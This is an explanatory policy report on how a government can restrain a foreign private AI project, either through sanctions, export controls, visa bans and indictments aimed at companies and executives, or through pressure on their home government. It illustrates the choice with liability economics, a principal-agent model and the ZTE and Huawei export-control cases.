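# Restraining private AI projects from abroad: targeting companies and executives or pressing their governments

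## Two ways to restrain a private AI project from abroad

A government that objects to what a company in another country is doing can act on the company itself. It can refuse the company goods, freeze its money, turn its managers away at the border or charge them with crimes. It can also ask or force the government of the country where the company is headquartered to restrain it. Both approaches are much older than artificial intelligence (AI). Governments have tried them on arms dealers, banks, telecoms makers and terrorist groups, and since 2019 the United States has applied some of these measures to foreign AI developers.

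A government that wants to restrain an AI project in another country (the outside government) can target the company and leaders running the project, or it can press their home government, which has legal power over them because they are on its soil. Direct targeting means measures against a named company or person. Government pressure means demands, threats or penalties directed at the home government to make it restrain its own companies.

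The outside government controls access to its own goods, banks and territory, but it has no police in the other country, and its courts cannot make a data centre there shut down. Home governments can send inspectors, seize computers and arrest people, and some use exit bans to keep people from leaving. But they may have to pass a law first. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a US House of Representatives bill, unveiled in July 2026 after a hacking incident involving OpenAI, that would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky AI models. Presumably the bill's sponsors thought the existing powers were too weak or too unclear.

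Private companies build most frontier models, the most capable AI systems at any given time, so an outside government that wants to restrain a project has to decide whether to press the company or its government. Most of these companies are in the United States or China. By contrast, nuclear weapons are normally built by states, so an outside government that wants that work stopped eventually has to deal with the state. An AI company has investors, executives and customers, many with interests in several countries, and it recruits staff from abroad. It also needs advanced chips, which no country makes entirely by itself. American firms design most of them, and a Taiwanese company manufactures most of them with machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. A senior US official told Reuters that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had tried to obtain restricted American chips through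 shell companies in Southeast Asia, according to Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action*.

A company's or person's exposure is what they would lose if an outside government cut them off. Wide use of a company's products abroad can make its exposure look larger than it is. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) says that Chinese open-source models handle the majority of the world's AI workloads. But many of these are open-weight models, meaning that the developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download, and users who download them may never pay the developer anything.

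### Acting on the company and its leaders

The United States has the most developed set of tools for direct targeting. The Entity List comes up most often in disputes over technology. It names foreign parties that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods and technology. The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), runs it. According to BIS's *Entity List* page, BIS first published it in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction programmes. The grounds for listing have since widened to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy.

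A listing begins with a committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury. BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* requires them to have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the party has taken part in such activity or poses a significant risk of doing so, but they don't have to prove a crime or go to court. Once Commerce publishes the listing, anyone who wants to send the company an item covered by the Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on exports of commercial and dual-use goods, must apply for a licence if the company's entry requires one. The entry also sets out how officials will treat the application, and in practice they are likely to refuse it.

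The duty therefore falls on suppliers, including foreign ones. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to certain goods made abroad with US technology. A footnote in a company's entry on the list applies a version of this rule to that company, and one such footnote covers chipmaking equipment from third countries. The list does not freeze the company's money or stop customers from buying from it.

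A company can also end up on the list because of a dispute between its home government and the United States. BIS officials sometimes visit a foreign buyer to check that it is using American goods as promised. If the home government keeps blocking these visits, BIS can list the company for that reason, even if the company has no control over the obstruction.

The committee can remove a company from the list if it has stopped the conduct and is unlikely to resume it. But removal is harder than listing because it takes a unanimous vote rather than a majority, according to the US trade regulations reproduced on the site CustomsMobile.

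A denial order is broader and bars the named party from taking part in any transaction in US-controlled goods. Under the standard wording, in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 764*, the company may not buy, sell, store, transport or finance such goods, or benefit from a transaction in them. Others may not supply the company with these goods, help it acquire them, or install, maintain or repair the ones it already owns. For an AI company, the ban on servicing could matter as much as the ban on new purchases, since a data centre needs constant maintenance. BIS can extend the order to related firms and people after giving them notice and a chance to comment. Commerce used a denial order against the Chinese telecoms maker ZTE and the Entity List against its larger rival Huawei.

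The legal grounds for a denial order are narrower than its effects. BIS's *Part 764* provides for denial orders as a sanction for breaking export law or certain related statutes, or as a protective measure, for instance to prevent an imminent violation. If a foreign company has bought all its chips lawfully and is not about to use them unlawfully, BIS has no obvious ground for an order, however dangerous the company's model may be.

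An asset freeze restricts the use of money and property. In the United States, most freezes rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. Under the act, once the president declares a national emergency over a foreign threat, the president can regulate or prohibit foreign-exchange dealings and certain bank transfers, and block property. An executive order sets the criteria for a freeze, and officials then name the companies and people who meet them. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers the freezes.

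From that moment, every American person or firm holding property of the listed party must block it. As OFAC explains, the owner keeps legal title but can no longer sell, withdraw or use the property without permission. A bank moves the funds into a separate interest-bearing account and reports the block within ten business days. American citizens and companies, wherever they are, must also generally stop dealing with the listed party.

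Two further rules extend a freeze beyond the listed party. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) sets out the 50 Percent Rule, under which a freeze also covers any company in which blocked persons together own half or more. Freezing the property of a founder with a 20 per cent stake therefore leaves the company unfrozen, unless other blocked owners bring the total to at least 50 per cent. Through secondary sanctions, OFAC can also penalise a foreign bank for dealing with the listed party, for instance by cutting off the accounts the bank uses to make payments in the United States. Few banks would take that risk for one customer, so a company whose assets are frozen usually loses access to banks far outside the United States as well.

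A visa ban bars a named person from entering a country. US law offers two main routes to one, described in *Statutory Bases for Travel Bans and Restrictions* by NAFSA, an association for international education. The Secretary of State can exclude a person whose entry could have serious adverse consequences for foreign policy, and the president can suspend the entry of whole classes of people by proclamation. Neither route requires a crime, and the person does not have to be an official. In July 2026, for example, the State Department used the first route against people it links to what it calls far-left terrorist groups, according to JURIST's *Marco Rubio announces visa restriction policy targeting members of ‘far-left terrorist’ groups* (2026).

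Executives whose assets the United States freezes are usually also barred from entering the country. President Obama's Proclamation 8693 (Federal Register, 2011) suspended the entry of people whose property the United States had blocked under a series of IEEPA orders, though the Secretary of State can make exceptions.

An indictment is a formal criminal charge. Unlike the other tools, it requires an offence under the outside government's own law and, for any punishment of a person, a defendant in court. Building a powerful AI model in one's own country is not an offence under US export law, but smuggling chips for it may be. Under BIS's enforcement rules, a person who wilfully breaks the export rules, or conspires or helps someone else to do so, faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. These penalties take effect only if the defendant travels to the United States or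 to a country willing to hand them over. A conviction can also bring a denial of export privileges for up to ten years under federal regulations.

The U.S. Congress's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023) combines several of these tools against foreigners who engage in significant theft of American trade secrets. It authorises sanctions including asset freezes, placement on the Entity List and visa restrictions, which the president can waive in the national interest, according to the summary on the legislation tracker BillTrack50. A newer bill, which a House committee advanced in April 2026, would create a public list of those responsible for extracting capabilities from American AI models and authorise sanctions on them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

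The European Union and China have similar tools. EU member states' ministers can impose asset freezes and travel bans on named people and companies by unanimous vote in the Council, while national authorities license sensitive exports under a common regulation. China's Ministry of Commerce runs an Unreliable Entity List, which it can use to bar foreign companies from Chinese trade and investment, and a separate control list under the Export Control Law of 2020. Under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, Chinese authorities can also freeze the property of named people and organisations, refuse them visas and forbid dealings with them.

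### Acting through the home government

The mildest form of pressure on a home government is a private demand, in which diplomats or leaders ask it to inspect a project, halt it or change its rules. The government can then comply without seeming to give in. It can also do nothing without damaging its reputation, and outsiders will rarely learn which it did.

In a public ultimatum, the outside government states its demand and a penalty, often with a deadline. The publicity makes the threat more believable, because backing down would be embarrassing. Giving in publicly would also embarrass the home government, which may find it harder to accept a demand it would have met quietly.

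An ultimatum usually carries the threat of country-wide measures. OFAC distinguishes among sanctions on listed persons, sanctions that block a whole government's property, and sanctions that prohibit most dealings with an entire country, such as Cuba, Iran or North Korea. Visa restrictions can serve the same purpose. Once the Secretary of Homeland Security gives notice that a country is refusing to take back nationals whom the United States wants to deport, the State Department's *Discontinuation of Visa issuance under INA 243(d)* directs American consular officers there to stop granting one or both main classes of visa until the country accepts them. In January 2025, after Colombia's president turned back two deportation flights, the department briefly suspended visas at its embassy in Bogotá, and people who had no part in his decision lost their visa appointments. NAFSA points out that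 the department did not publicly invoke section 243(d).

Country-wide export controls are harder to classify. They put pressure on the home government if the outside government offers to lift its controls on chips once the home government reins in its developers. If the outside government means to keep the controls regardless, they only deprive every company in the country of chips, and the home government gains nothing by cooperating. Official statements often leave it unclear which a government intends.

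A treaty duty differs from all of these because the home government has accepted it in advance. UN members must carry out the Security Council's binding decisions, and Proclamation 8693 cites that obligation as a reason for enforcing the Council's travel bans. If states agreed on a treaty limiting the training of frontier models, an outside government could similarly ask the home government to do what the treaty already required.

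The two channels overlap in practice. When the United States barred Thai officials in March 2025 over the forced return of 40 Uyghurs to China, it acted against individuals to influence a government. A home government may also treat a measure against one of its companies as a measure against itself. In June 2026, for example, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson accused Washington of abusing the Entity List to suppress Chinese companies, as reported in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). By then, the Trump administration had left an approved listing of DeepSeek unpublished, reportedly to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

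### What the outside government is trying to achieve

Each of the five tools of direct targeting takes away something the company needs or its leaders want, but none includes an order to stop building a model. The intended result varies, and people who argue about whether sanctions "work" often have different aims in mind.

Stopping a project is the hardest aim to achieve. Either someone who controls the project has to end it, or the project has to run out of something it cannot replace. The outside government also needs a way to know that the work has ended and has not moved to another company or a state laboratory. Slowing a project is much easier because it does not require anyone's agreement. If chips become scarcer or more expensive, the next model may arrive later even if the company opposes the policy.

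An outside government that wants to change one practice, such as smuggling chips or skipping a safety test, needs the company's cooperation, so the company must have something to gain by cooperating. The rules for leaving the Entity List fit this aim fairly well, and OFAC also gives a positive change in behaviour as one possible reason for removing a name from its lists. If the aim is to punish past conduct, a fine or prison sentence can succeed completely even if the project carries on as before. The punishment may also deter other companies, but that claim needs separate evidence.

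The dispute over copying American models shows how easily these aims can be confused. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on Chinese labs that had built their models on "theft", and a White House adviser accused Moonshot of covertly copying a model from the American developer Anthropic through distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Fedasiuk argues that the United States should sanction industrial-scale fraud but not distillation itself, because every lab uses the technique and nobody could enforce a ban. Fedasiuk also expects that ending the covert copying would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

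If the threat made Moonshot stop the copying, but a year later the company released an even stronger model from its own research, the threat would have changed a practice without stopping the project. Judging whether it had slowed the project would require guessing when the model would otherwise have appeared.

Success therefore has to be judged against the aim the outside government stated when it acted. This test has a weakness, since governments are often vague about their aims and sometimes state one while pursuing another. But without it, any harm to the company can look like success, even if it has no effect on the project.

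## Does it matter who pays the penalty?

A company and its home government can pass money to each other. If the United States cuts a Chinese developer off from American customers, the Chinese government can make up some of the loss with subsidies or cheap loans. If the United States instead raises tariffs on China because of the developer, the Chinese government can recover some of the cost by taxing the developer. The party a foreign government sanctions may therefore not be the one that bears the cost.

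Lawyers and economists have long studied a domestic version of this problem. When a delivery driver injures someone, should the victim be able to sue the driver, the employer or both? Holding an employer liable for an employee's acts is called vicarious liability. *An Economic Analysis of State and Individual Responsibility under International Law* (Posner and Sykes, 2006) applies the same reasoning to states, treating the state as the employer and its officials and citizens as the employees.

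### When the choice of target makes no difference

Earlier work on vicarious liability contains an equivalence result, which Posner and Sykes call "a kind of indifference theorem". Making the employer liable as well as the employee changes nothing, except perhaps the cost of going to court, if three conditions hold: employees can pay any judgment against them, employers and employees can shift liability between themselves by contract at no cost, and victims can always collect from the employee.

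Suppose the law makes only the driver liable for an accident. The driver and the employer will agree on whatever split of the bill suits them both. Perhaps the driver should bear most of it, as a reason to be careful, or perhaps the employer should, because one accident could ruin the driver. If the law changes so that victims collect from the employer, the total bill stays the same, and so does the best split. The two can write a contract that restores that split, which gives the driver exactly as much reason to be careful as before.

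A company is like the driver, and its home government is like the employer. If they can compensate each other freely, a penalty of a given size has the same effect on an AI project whichever of them it falls on, and that effect depends on how much the project is worth to the two together. The outside government may as well choose the target that is easier to penalize.

The analogy is loose in one respect, because damages are a fixed sum that goes to the victim, whereas an outside government can usually do far more harm to a state than to a single company, and much of that harm is lost trade, which hurts both countries. Kornhauser (1982), in *An Economic Analysis of the Choice Between Enterprise and Personal Liability*, also treated the public sector separately, arguing that liability on the enterprise produces more care in private firms, but that with public bodies the crucial question is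 whether to impose liability at all.

### Why penalise a state for what its citizens do

Posner and Sykes argue that state responsibility is useful mainly because it leads the state to watch and restrain the people who cause the harm. They would hold a state responsible for its citizens' acts only if it can monitor those citizens at reasonable cost and the remedies against the citizens themselves are too weak. Those remedies may be weak because the wrongdoers have little money, are immune from suit or, like most executives of a foreign AI company, live beyond the reach of the victim's courts.

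An employer who can easily see whether workers take a precaution can require it and dismiss anyone who doesn't comply. If the work happens somewhere remote and even careful workers have accidents, the employer can only punish bad outcomes, and may have to pay workers more to accept that risk. Homeowners usually aren't liable for a plumber's mistakes, partly because most wouldn't know which precautions to ask for. A home government whose officials can't tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary one is in much the same position.

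Posner and Sykes find that control matters in international cases too. When student militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, the International Court of Justice held Iran responsible once its government had approved the seizure and done nothing to remove them. The court did not hold the United States responsible for abuses by the Contras, the insurgents it trained and funded in Nicaragua. On their reading, Iran could probably have ended the occupation with an order, but the United States could not have prevented the Contras' crimes. They concede that this explanation is open to question, since the United States could have threatened to cut off its aid.

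The Corfu Channel case is closer to the position of a government with a private AI project on its soil. In 1946 two British ships struck mines in Albanian waters. Britain couldn't prove that Albania had laid them, and Albania didn't seem to have the naval capacity. The court still held Albania liable, because Albania could easily have observed the minelaying and had warned nobody.

Under the general rule, though, a state is not responsible for what private citizens do unless it instructs, directs or controls them. It only has to give foreigners access to working courts. A developer's conduct would therefore seldom put its home government in breach of international law. An outside government can refuse visas or restrict its own exports without first winning a lawsuit, but pressure on a government that can't monitor the project is still mostly wasted.

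Even a government that can supervise a project may not respond as a company would. Shareholders mostly want profit and can remove managers who lose them money, while voters care about many things and can remove leaders only at elections. Posner and Sykes still expect democratic governments to react, because sanctions hurt domestic groups that then lobby for a change of policy, but they expect the reaction to depend on political harm, which may differ from economic harm. They call the idea that bureaucracies simply minimise what they have to pay "an optimistic conjecture". Authoritarian governments may police their officials even better than democracies if their leaders want to, but when the leader is the one breaking the rules, there is nobody above them to respond to the penalty.

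The right size of the penalty depends on the aim. Posner and Sykes want it to equal the harm, so that a state can still take actions that benefit it more than they hurt others. An outside government that wants to stop a project needs a penalty larger than the project's value to whoever controls it. If only half of breaches are detected, the penalty has to double to have the same effect. Posner and Sykes think this rarely matters between states, since most violations of international law are easy to detect. A training run inside an ordinary-looking data centre could be an exception.

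Some scholars reject the whole economic approach. Commenting on a later book by Posner and Sykes, Hafner-Burton and Victor point out in *Posner and Sykes Book Symposium* that people who value law for its legitimacy and the social order it creates will find the economic view too narrow. The objection has some force here, because a government that would have halted a project in return for a modest favour may refuse a much larger one if accepting it looks like obeying a foreign power.

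### Why penalise individuals as well

In domestic law, prison sentences for employees supplement company liability because companies can't imprison anyone. Because states can, Posner and Sykes expect that a suitable penalty on a state will usually lead it to imprison its own wrongdoers where that is useful. They see a need for international criminal penalties only where this fails.

They give five reasons why penalising the state might fail. The wrongdoer may be a leader with no superior, such as Hitler. The state may be too weak or too poor for a penalty to change its behaviour. Other countries may be unwilling to punish it, for instance after a war, when sanctions would worsen a humanitarian crisis. Two states at war may already be hurting each other as much as they can, leaving no further penalty to threaten. Finally, penalties on states can be very costly to administer and can destroy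 a lot of trade, so they may cost more than prison, which economists usually consider an expensive punishment.

The cost of punishing a state is probably the reason that applies best to AI, because the United States and China have so much trade to lose. State weakness hardly applies to either. The wartime reason could apply in a milder form if the two governments had already imposed most of the restrictions they were willing to bear.

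Posner and Sykes also explain why piracy became an international crime while ordinary murder did not. Every state can enforce a law against murder on its own territory, but no state controlled the high seas, so making states responsible for their pirates would have produced little policing. A data centre stands on some state's territory, so a government could normally police it. That weakens the case for bypassing the home government, unless it is unwilling to act.

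### What breaks the equivalence

The equivalence result fails most obviously when the company has too little to lose. If a developer sells only at home and already has its chips, the most an outside government can make it lose may be much less than the project is worth. The developer's home government has far more at stake abroad, so the outside government may have to press that government instead.

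A penalty that could destroy the company does not always work either. Hamdani and Klement, writing about professional firms such as the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, argue that harsh penalties on the firm can discourage it from looking for misconduct among its own people. One possible reason, which Posner and Sykes mention in passing, is that active monitoring creates records that an opponent could use in court.

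The result also fails if the home government can't see or control the project. The government may then bear the whole penalty without being able to change anything. It could offer to pay the company to stop, but it couldn't check that the work had ended.

Compensation can also be blocked. Governments do compensate companies for sanctions, as Russia's has done, but money can't replace everything that sanctions take away. A subsidy doesn't help a developer buy chips that no supplier may sell to it, and no home government can admit a barred executive to the United States. It is even harder for a company to compensate its government. A company might reimburse a fine, but it could hardly cover the losses from tariffs on the whole country's exports.

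Finally, the result can fail if the people who run the company have different goals from its owners. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, use a numerical example to show why penalties on employees can then be useful even though the company is fully liable.

In the example, an accident costs $500,000. Its probability is 4 per cent if the employee is careless and 1 per cent if the employee takes care, which costs the employee $2,000 in effort. Care is worthwhile because it cuts the expected harm from $20,000 to $5,000. The employee will take the job only for a net $30,000, and the firm can do no more than withhold the wage after an accident. The firm has to offer $32,323 to leave a careful employee with $30,000. But a careless employee on that wage can expect $31,030, because the added risk of losing it matters less than the effort saved.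 The employee is therefore careless, even though the firm pays for every accident and would much prefer care.

If the state fines the employee a further $100,000 after an accident, the wage has to rise to $33,333 to make up for the risk. The careful employee still expects a net $30,000, but the careless one expects only $28,000. The fine also lowers the firm's expected cost per employee from $50,000 to $38,000, or to $37,000 if the state reduces the firm's own liability by the amount of the fine. According to Polinsky and Shavell, raising the firm's liability above the full harm would have added nothing, because the firm was already doing all it could to control its employee.

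This supports personal sanctions on AI executives in one situation, where the board would accept the outside government's demand but can't control a founder who won't. If the board wants the project as much as the founder does, it can pay the founder for the risk. Even in the example, the higher wage includes $1,000 to cover a 1 per cent chance of a $100,000 fine. Polinsky and Shavell would let firms reimburse their employees' fines as long as the total liability equals the harm, but an outside government that wanted to stop a project would see reimbursement as a way around its penalty.

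Years in prison are much harder to reimburse than a fine. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) treat prison as a second-best alternative when a person has too few assets for a fine to work. Many heads of AI companies are instead so rich that an ordinary fine would mean little to them, which is a similar reason to consider prison.

Polinsky and Shavell argue that employees should face personal sanctions only if they fall below a set standard of care. Employees who meet the standard avoid punishment altogether, so a penalty of limited size can secure more care than it would if it followed every accident. By the same logic, a visa ban for executives who skip a specified safety test should change behaviour more than a ban imposed after any serious incident. However, someone has to be able to verify the test, and if officials often make mistakes, executives may drop worthwhile projects to avoid a ban.

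### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a project is worth 10 to a company and 15 to its home government, and the company could lose up to 12 abroad. An outside government threatens to take all 12 unless the company ends the project. Without help, the company would give in, because it would lose 12 to keep something worth 10. But if the home government pays it 3 to continue, the company comes out 1 ahead and the government keeps a project worth 15. Together they value the project at 25, so a penalty on the company would have to exceed 25 to stop the project, and the company has only 12 to lose.

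If the company could also compensate its government freely, pressure on the government would need to exceed 25 as well, and the equivalence result would hold. The outside government could split the penalty, with 12 on the company and a little over 13 on the company's government. Without payments from the company, its government would give up the project under any penalty above 15.

If the government values the project at only 1, the answer is reversed, and direct targeting can succeed. Under a penalty of 12, the company needs at least 2 from its government to continue, but the government will pay no more than 1. Any penalty above 11 is therefore enough, and the company has enough exposure for a penalty of that size.

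Stopping the project may be costly for the home government, which has to pay inspectors and may scare off investors or have to fight a popular company. If this cost of control is 4, pressure has to exceed the project's value to the government by 4. The table gives the penalty needed in each case, assuming the company doesn't compensate its government.

| Who faces the penalty | Project worth 15 to the government | Project worth 1 to the government |
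|---|---|---|
| Company, without compensation | more than 10 | more than 10 |
| Company, with compensation from its government | more than 25 | more than 11 |
| Government, if control costs nothing | more than 15 | more than 1 |
| Government, if control costs 4 | more than 19 | more than 5 |

Once compensation is possible, pressing the government takes a smaller penalty than targeting the company in both columns, except in the right-hand column if the loss from control exceeds 10. But a smaller penalty does not necessarily hurt the outside government less, since it may lose more from a modest trade dispute with a state than from cutting off one company.

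All the figures double if the outside government would discover the project only half the time. Direct targeting then fails even in the right-hand column, where it would need more than 22. In practice, outsiders don't know the values either, and a home government that would give up a project for very little has a strong reason to pretend it wouldn't.

### Punishing a government for what it only partly controls

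In the illustration, the home government can stop the project once it decides to accept the burden of doing so. In practice, a home government can often only try. It may raid smugglers and still miss some, and the outside government may be unable to tell whether it failed through neglect or bad luck. *The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (Padró i Miquel and Yared, 2012) analyses this kind of relationship, in which a stronger party (the principal) relies on a local authority (the agent) to prevent "disturbances", meaning riots, raids or terrorism.

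In each period of the model, the principal either leaves the agent alone or intervenes. An agent left alone secretly chooses between high effort, which is burdensome, and none. A disturbance of random size follows. Large disturbances are more likely if the agent made no effort, but they can happen even if it made high effort. A principal that intervenes deals with the disturbances itself and decides how much extra force to use. The extra force harms both sides and does not reduce the current disturbances, so it serves only as punishment.

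The results assume that both parties are better off if the agent makes the effort than if the principal intervenes, but that the principal would rather intervene than leave an idle agent in charge. If they met only once, the agent would do nothing, and the principal, expecting this, would intervene with the least force possible. If they deal with each other repeatedly, they can reach a better outcome in which the principal leaves the agent alone as long as disturbances stay below a threshold. When one exceeds it, the principal punishes the agent for a while and then resumes cooperating.

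The agent in this equilibrium always makes the effort, so the principal punishes it only for bad luck. The principal still has to punish, because an agent that expected forgiveness would stop trying. Very large disturbances are much more likely when the agent neglects the effort than when it makes it, so punishing only those above the threshold gives the agent a strong incentive with relatively few undeserved punishments.

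The punishment recurs because the principal can't commit to punishing the agent forever. If it could, the threat would deter the agent so strongly that the principal would need to act less often. But a threat of permanent extra force isn't believable, because the principal would soon want to save itself the expense. It is willing to punish only if cooperation follows, so each punishment has to end, and the next large disturbance starts another.

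This creates a trade-off between harsh punishments and long ones. The harsher the punishment, the sooner cooperation must resume to make it worthwhile for the principal. Padró i Miquel and Yared derive the best level of force, i\*, from the condition

A / g′(i\*) = [(πₚ − πₐ)χ + A i\*] / [g(i\*) − η]

The left side is the ratio between A, the principal's loss from one more unit of force, and g′(i\*), the extra pain that unit causes the agent. The right side is the same ratio for one more period of punishment. The principal's loss in that period is the difference between the disturbances it expects when it intervenes (πₚ) and when the agent makes an effort (πₐ), multiplied by the loss from a disturbance (χ), plus the loss from using force. The agent suffers the punishment, g(i\*), but avoids the burden of effort, η. At the best level of force, adding force and adding time hurt the agent equally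 per unit of loss to the principal.

If effort becomes more burdensome for the agent, punishments become harsher, more frequent and shorter. If disturbances harm the principal more, punishments also become harsher but less frequent, because the stronger threat lets the principal forgive more. When both sides care a lot about the future, punishment almost never happens.

Other tools can replace force. If the principal can reward the agent and both are patient enough, the principal can come to rely on granting and withholding payments, and never intervene. If the principal can easily replace the agent, it does so instead of punishing it.

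Padró i Miquel and Yared compare the model with Israeli policy in the Palestinian territories, Russia's wars in Chechnya and Rome's dealings with the tribes across the Rhine. After Germanic rebels destroyed three legions in AD 9, Rome ravaged their lands from AD 14 to 16. Emperor Tiberius then called off the campaign and again held the tribes responsible for raids from their territory. More raids and reprisals followed in AD 21, 42 and 50. The pattern matches the model, but three cases chosen to illustrate a theory are a weak test of it.

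For AI, the home government is the natural agent, and its companies' breaches are the disturbances. The model probably fits chip smuggling best, because smuggling recurs, some cases come to light, and no government can prevent all of it. When DeepSeek reportedly looked for restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia, Washington could not easily have known whether the local authorities had been careless or unlucky. In such cases the model supports temporary penalties after large breaches, tolerance of small ones, and a reliable return to normal trade.

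The Entity List fits this advice poorly, because its voting rules make it harder to remove an entity than to add one. In the model, a principal that can commit to long punishments deters better, so those rules may make the threat more credible. But once penalized, a company or government that doubts the penalty will ever end has little reason to cooperate.

The model fits less well when the aim is to stop a frontier project. In the model, a principal who intervenes takes over the agent's job, as an army can take over policing a province. An outside government can't take over supervising laboratories in China or the United States. It can only make their work more expensive. Padró i Miquel and Yared say their main results hold even if the principal would rather tolerate an idle agent than intervene, so the model may still apply.

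Retaliation is a bigger problem. The agent in the model can shirk but can't retaliate, whereas China and the United States can. The threat also works only if the agent would rather make the effort than suffer the intervention. A government that sees frontier AI as vital to its security may prefer to suffer the penalties, and then the threat fails however well the outside government times them.

The model also treats each period as a fresh start. A smuggled shipment does limited damage, and the principal can wait for the next one before deciding whether the agent is trying. But AI capabilities accumulate, and a company that finishes training a dangerous system still has it after the punishment ends. If a single breach could be catastrophic, the outside government can't safely wait for repeated failures to reveal which home governments are making an effort. It would need inspections or some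 other way to observe that effort directly, which the principal in the model can't do.

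## Cutting off a company's suppliers: ZTE and Huawei

The United States has cut two large Chinese telecoms makers off from their suppliers, with different results. ZTE halted its main operations within a month, then paid a record fine, replaced its leadership and accepted monitors chosen by Washington. Huawei lost more than a quarter of its revenue in one year but reached no settlement, and by 2025 it had regained almost all of that revenue. Washington wasn't trying to stop an AI project in either case, but both companies depended on foreign chips, as AI developers do, and both had a home government that wanted them to survive.

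### ZTE's first punishment

Between 2010 and 2016 ZTE supplied Iranian phone networks with American equipment, in breach of the US embargo. The contracts were worth hundreds of millions of dollars, although the American goods came to only about $32 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *ZTE Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $430.4 Million*. Senior managers planned to route the goods through "isolation companies" to hide ZTE's part in the sales. ZTE paused the sales after Reuters reported on them in 2012, but resumed them while American investigators were still looking into the earlier ones. ZTE then had about 13 employees delete the evidence and hide the new sales, even from the accountants its own lawyers had hired.

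Commerce put ZTE on the Entity List on 7 March 2016. Its main evidence was two internal ZTE documents, one of which explained how to use shell companies to evade the embargo, according to a Commerce announcement in Iran Watch's *Secretary of Commerce Wilbur L. Ross, Jr. Announces $1.19 Billion Penalty* (2017). The listing had little time to hurt ZTE, because BIS suspended it with a temporary licence on 24 March, as the law firm WSGR noted. Even so, the prospect of losing its American parts led ZTE to come forward and negotiate, according to the Benton Institute's *ZTE to Pay $892 Million to U.S., Plead Guilty*. On 6 April, ZTE began to correct what it had told investigators.

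In March 2017 ZTE agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to break sanctions law, obstructing justice and making a false statement. The penalties came to $1.19 billion, of which ZTE had to pay $892 million. BIS suspended the other $300 million, along with a seven-year denial order that it could activate if ZTE broke the agreement. ZTE also accepted an independent compliance monitor for three years.

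ZTE would lose its American suppliers if it broke export law or lied to the US government, which should have been a strong incentive to comply, but it was already breaking the agreement. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*, ZTE had told the government that it had disciplined, or soon would discipline, 39 employees and officials who had taken part in the violations. When the bureau asked for proof in February 2018, ZTE had not sent the promised letters of reprimand and had paid 2016 bonuses to all but one of the people concerned.

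ZTE argued that it had no reason to risk a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company" just to avoid sending some letters and cutting some bonuses. BIS answered that ZTE had taken foolish risks throughout the investigation, and that its reasons didn't matter. BIS also concluded that if $892 million had not made the company truthful, another $300 million probably wouldn't either.

The question deserves a better answer, because relying on threats against a company means assuming that it will respond to them. One possible answer is that the managers who had to discipline employees were not the people a ban would hurt most. ZTE's legal department had drafted one of the evasion plans, and the chief executive at the time had approved it. Managers who punished subordinates for following that plan would have invited questions about themselves. Polinsky and Shavell's example of a firm that can't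 make its employee careful assumes that the firm wants to. ZTE's managers may not have wanted to, in which case a larger penalty on the company would not have helped much unless it also threatened their jobs.

### Three months without American parts

BIS activated the denial order on 15 April 2018 for the full seven years, though it could have chosen a shorter period. American companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30 per cent of the components in ZTE's products, including the Qualcomm chips in its smartphones, according to a legal commentary on JD Supra. Losing these components was enough to stop sales of whole products, since a phone can't be sold without its processor. On 9 May ZTE told investors that "the major operating activities of the company have ceased" (Meyer, 2018, *One of the World's Biggest Phone Firms Is Stopping Operations*).

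Four days later, President Trump wrote that he and President Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE back into business because "Too many jobs in China lost". He added that the Commerce Department had received its instructions. The law firm Thompson Hine (2018) says that Trump acted against the advice of law enforcement and intelligence officials. The radio station WBUR (2018) quoted Wall Street Journal reporting that the decision surprised many of Trump's aides and that the agencies had not discussed it with each other beforehand.

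The next day Trump gave two reasons: ZTE bought many of its parts from American companies, and its case was part of a larger trade deal and of his relationship with Xi. Michael Wessel, a member of a congressional commission on China, objected that ZTE already knew it had to obey American law to stay in business, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported.

In June the two sides settled. ZTE had to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow, which Commerce could collect if ZTE broke the rules again. It also had to replace the entire board and senior leadership of both companies under the ban and, for ten years, employ a team of compliance coordinators selected by BIS and answerable to it. The settlement included a new denial order, suspended for the same ten years. Commerce put the total penalties since 2017 at $2.29 billion, according to AJOT's *ZTE Board, Management Changes and Strictest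 BIS Compliance Requirements Ever*.

Borak (2018) reported in *ZTE Pays $1 Billion Fine to U.S. Over Sanctions Violations* that members of Congress tried to stop the administration from lifting the ban. They failed, and in July, after ZTE had made the escrow deposit, Commerce let it buy American goods again, three months into the seven-year order.

### What changed at ZTE and what Washington gave up

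The settlement was meant to change ZTE's behaviour, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche of $1.4 Billion* (2018). By that standard, the ban achieved a good deal. The leaders under whom ZTE had lied lost their positions. American-appointed monitors gained the right to follow compliance in real time from inside the Chinese company, without a treaty between the two governments. A government that wanted to check whether a foreign AI company was keeping a promise would need a similar arrangement.

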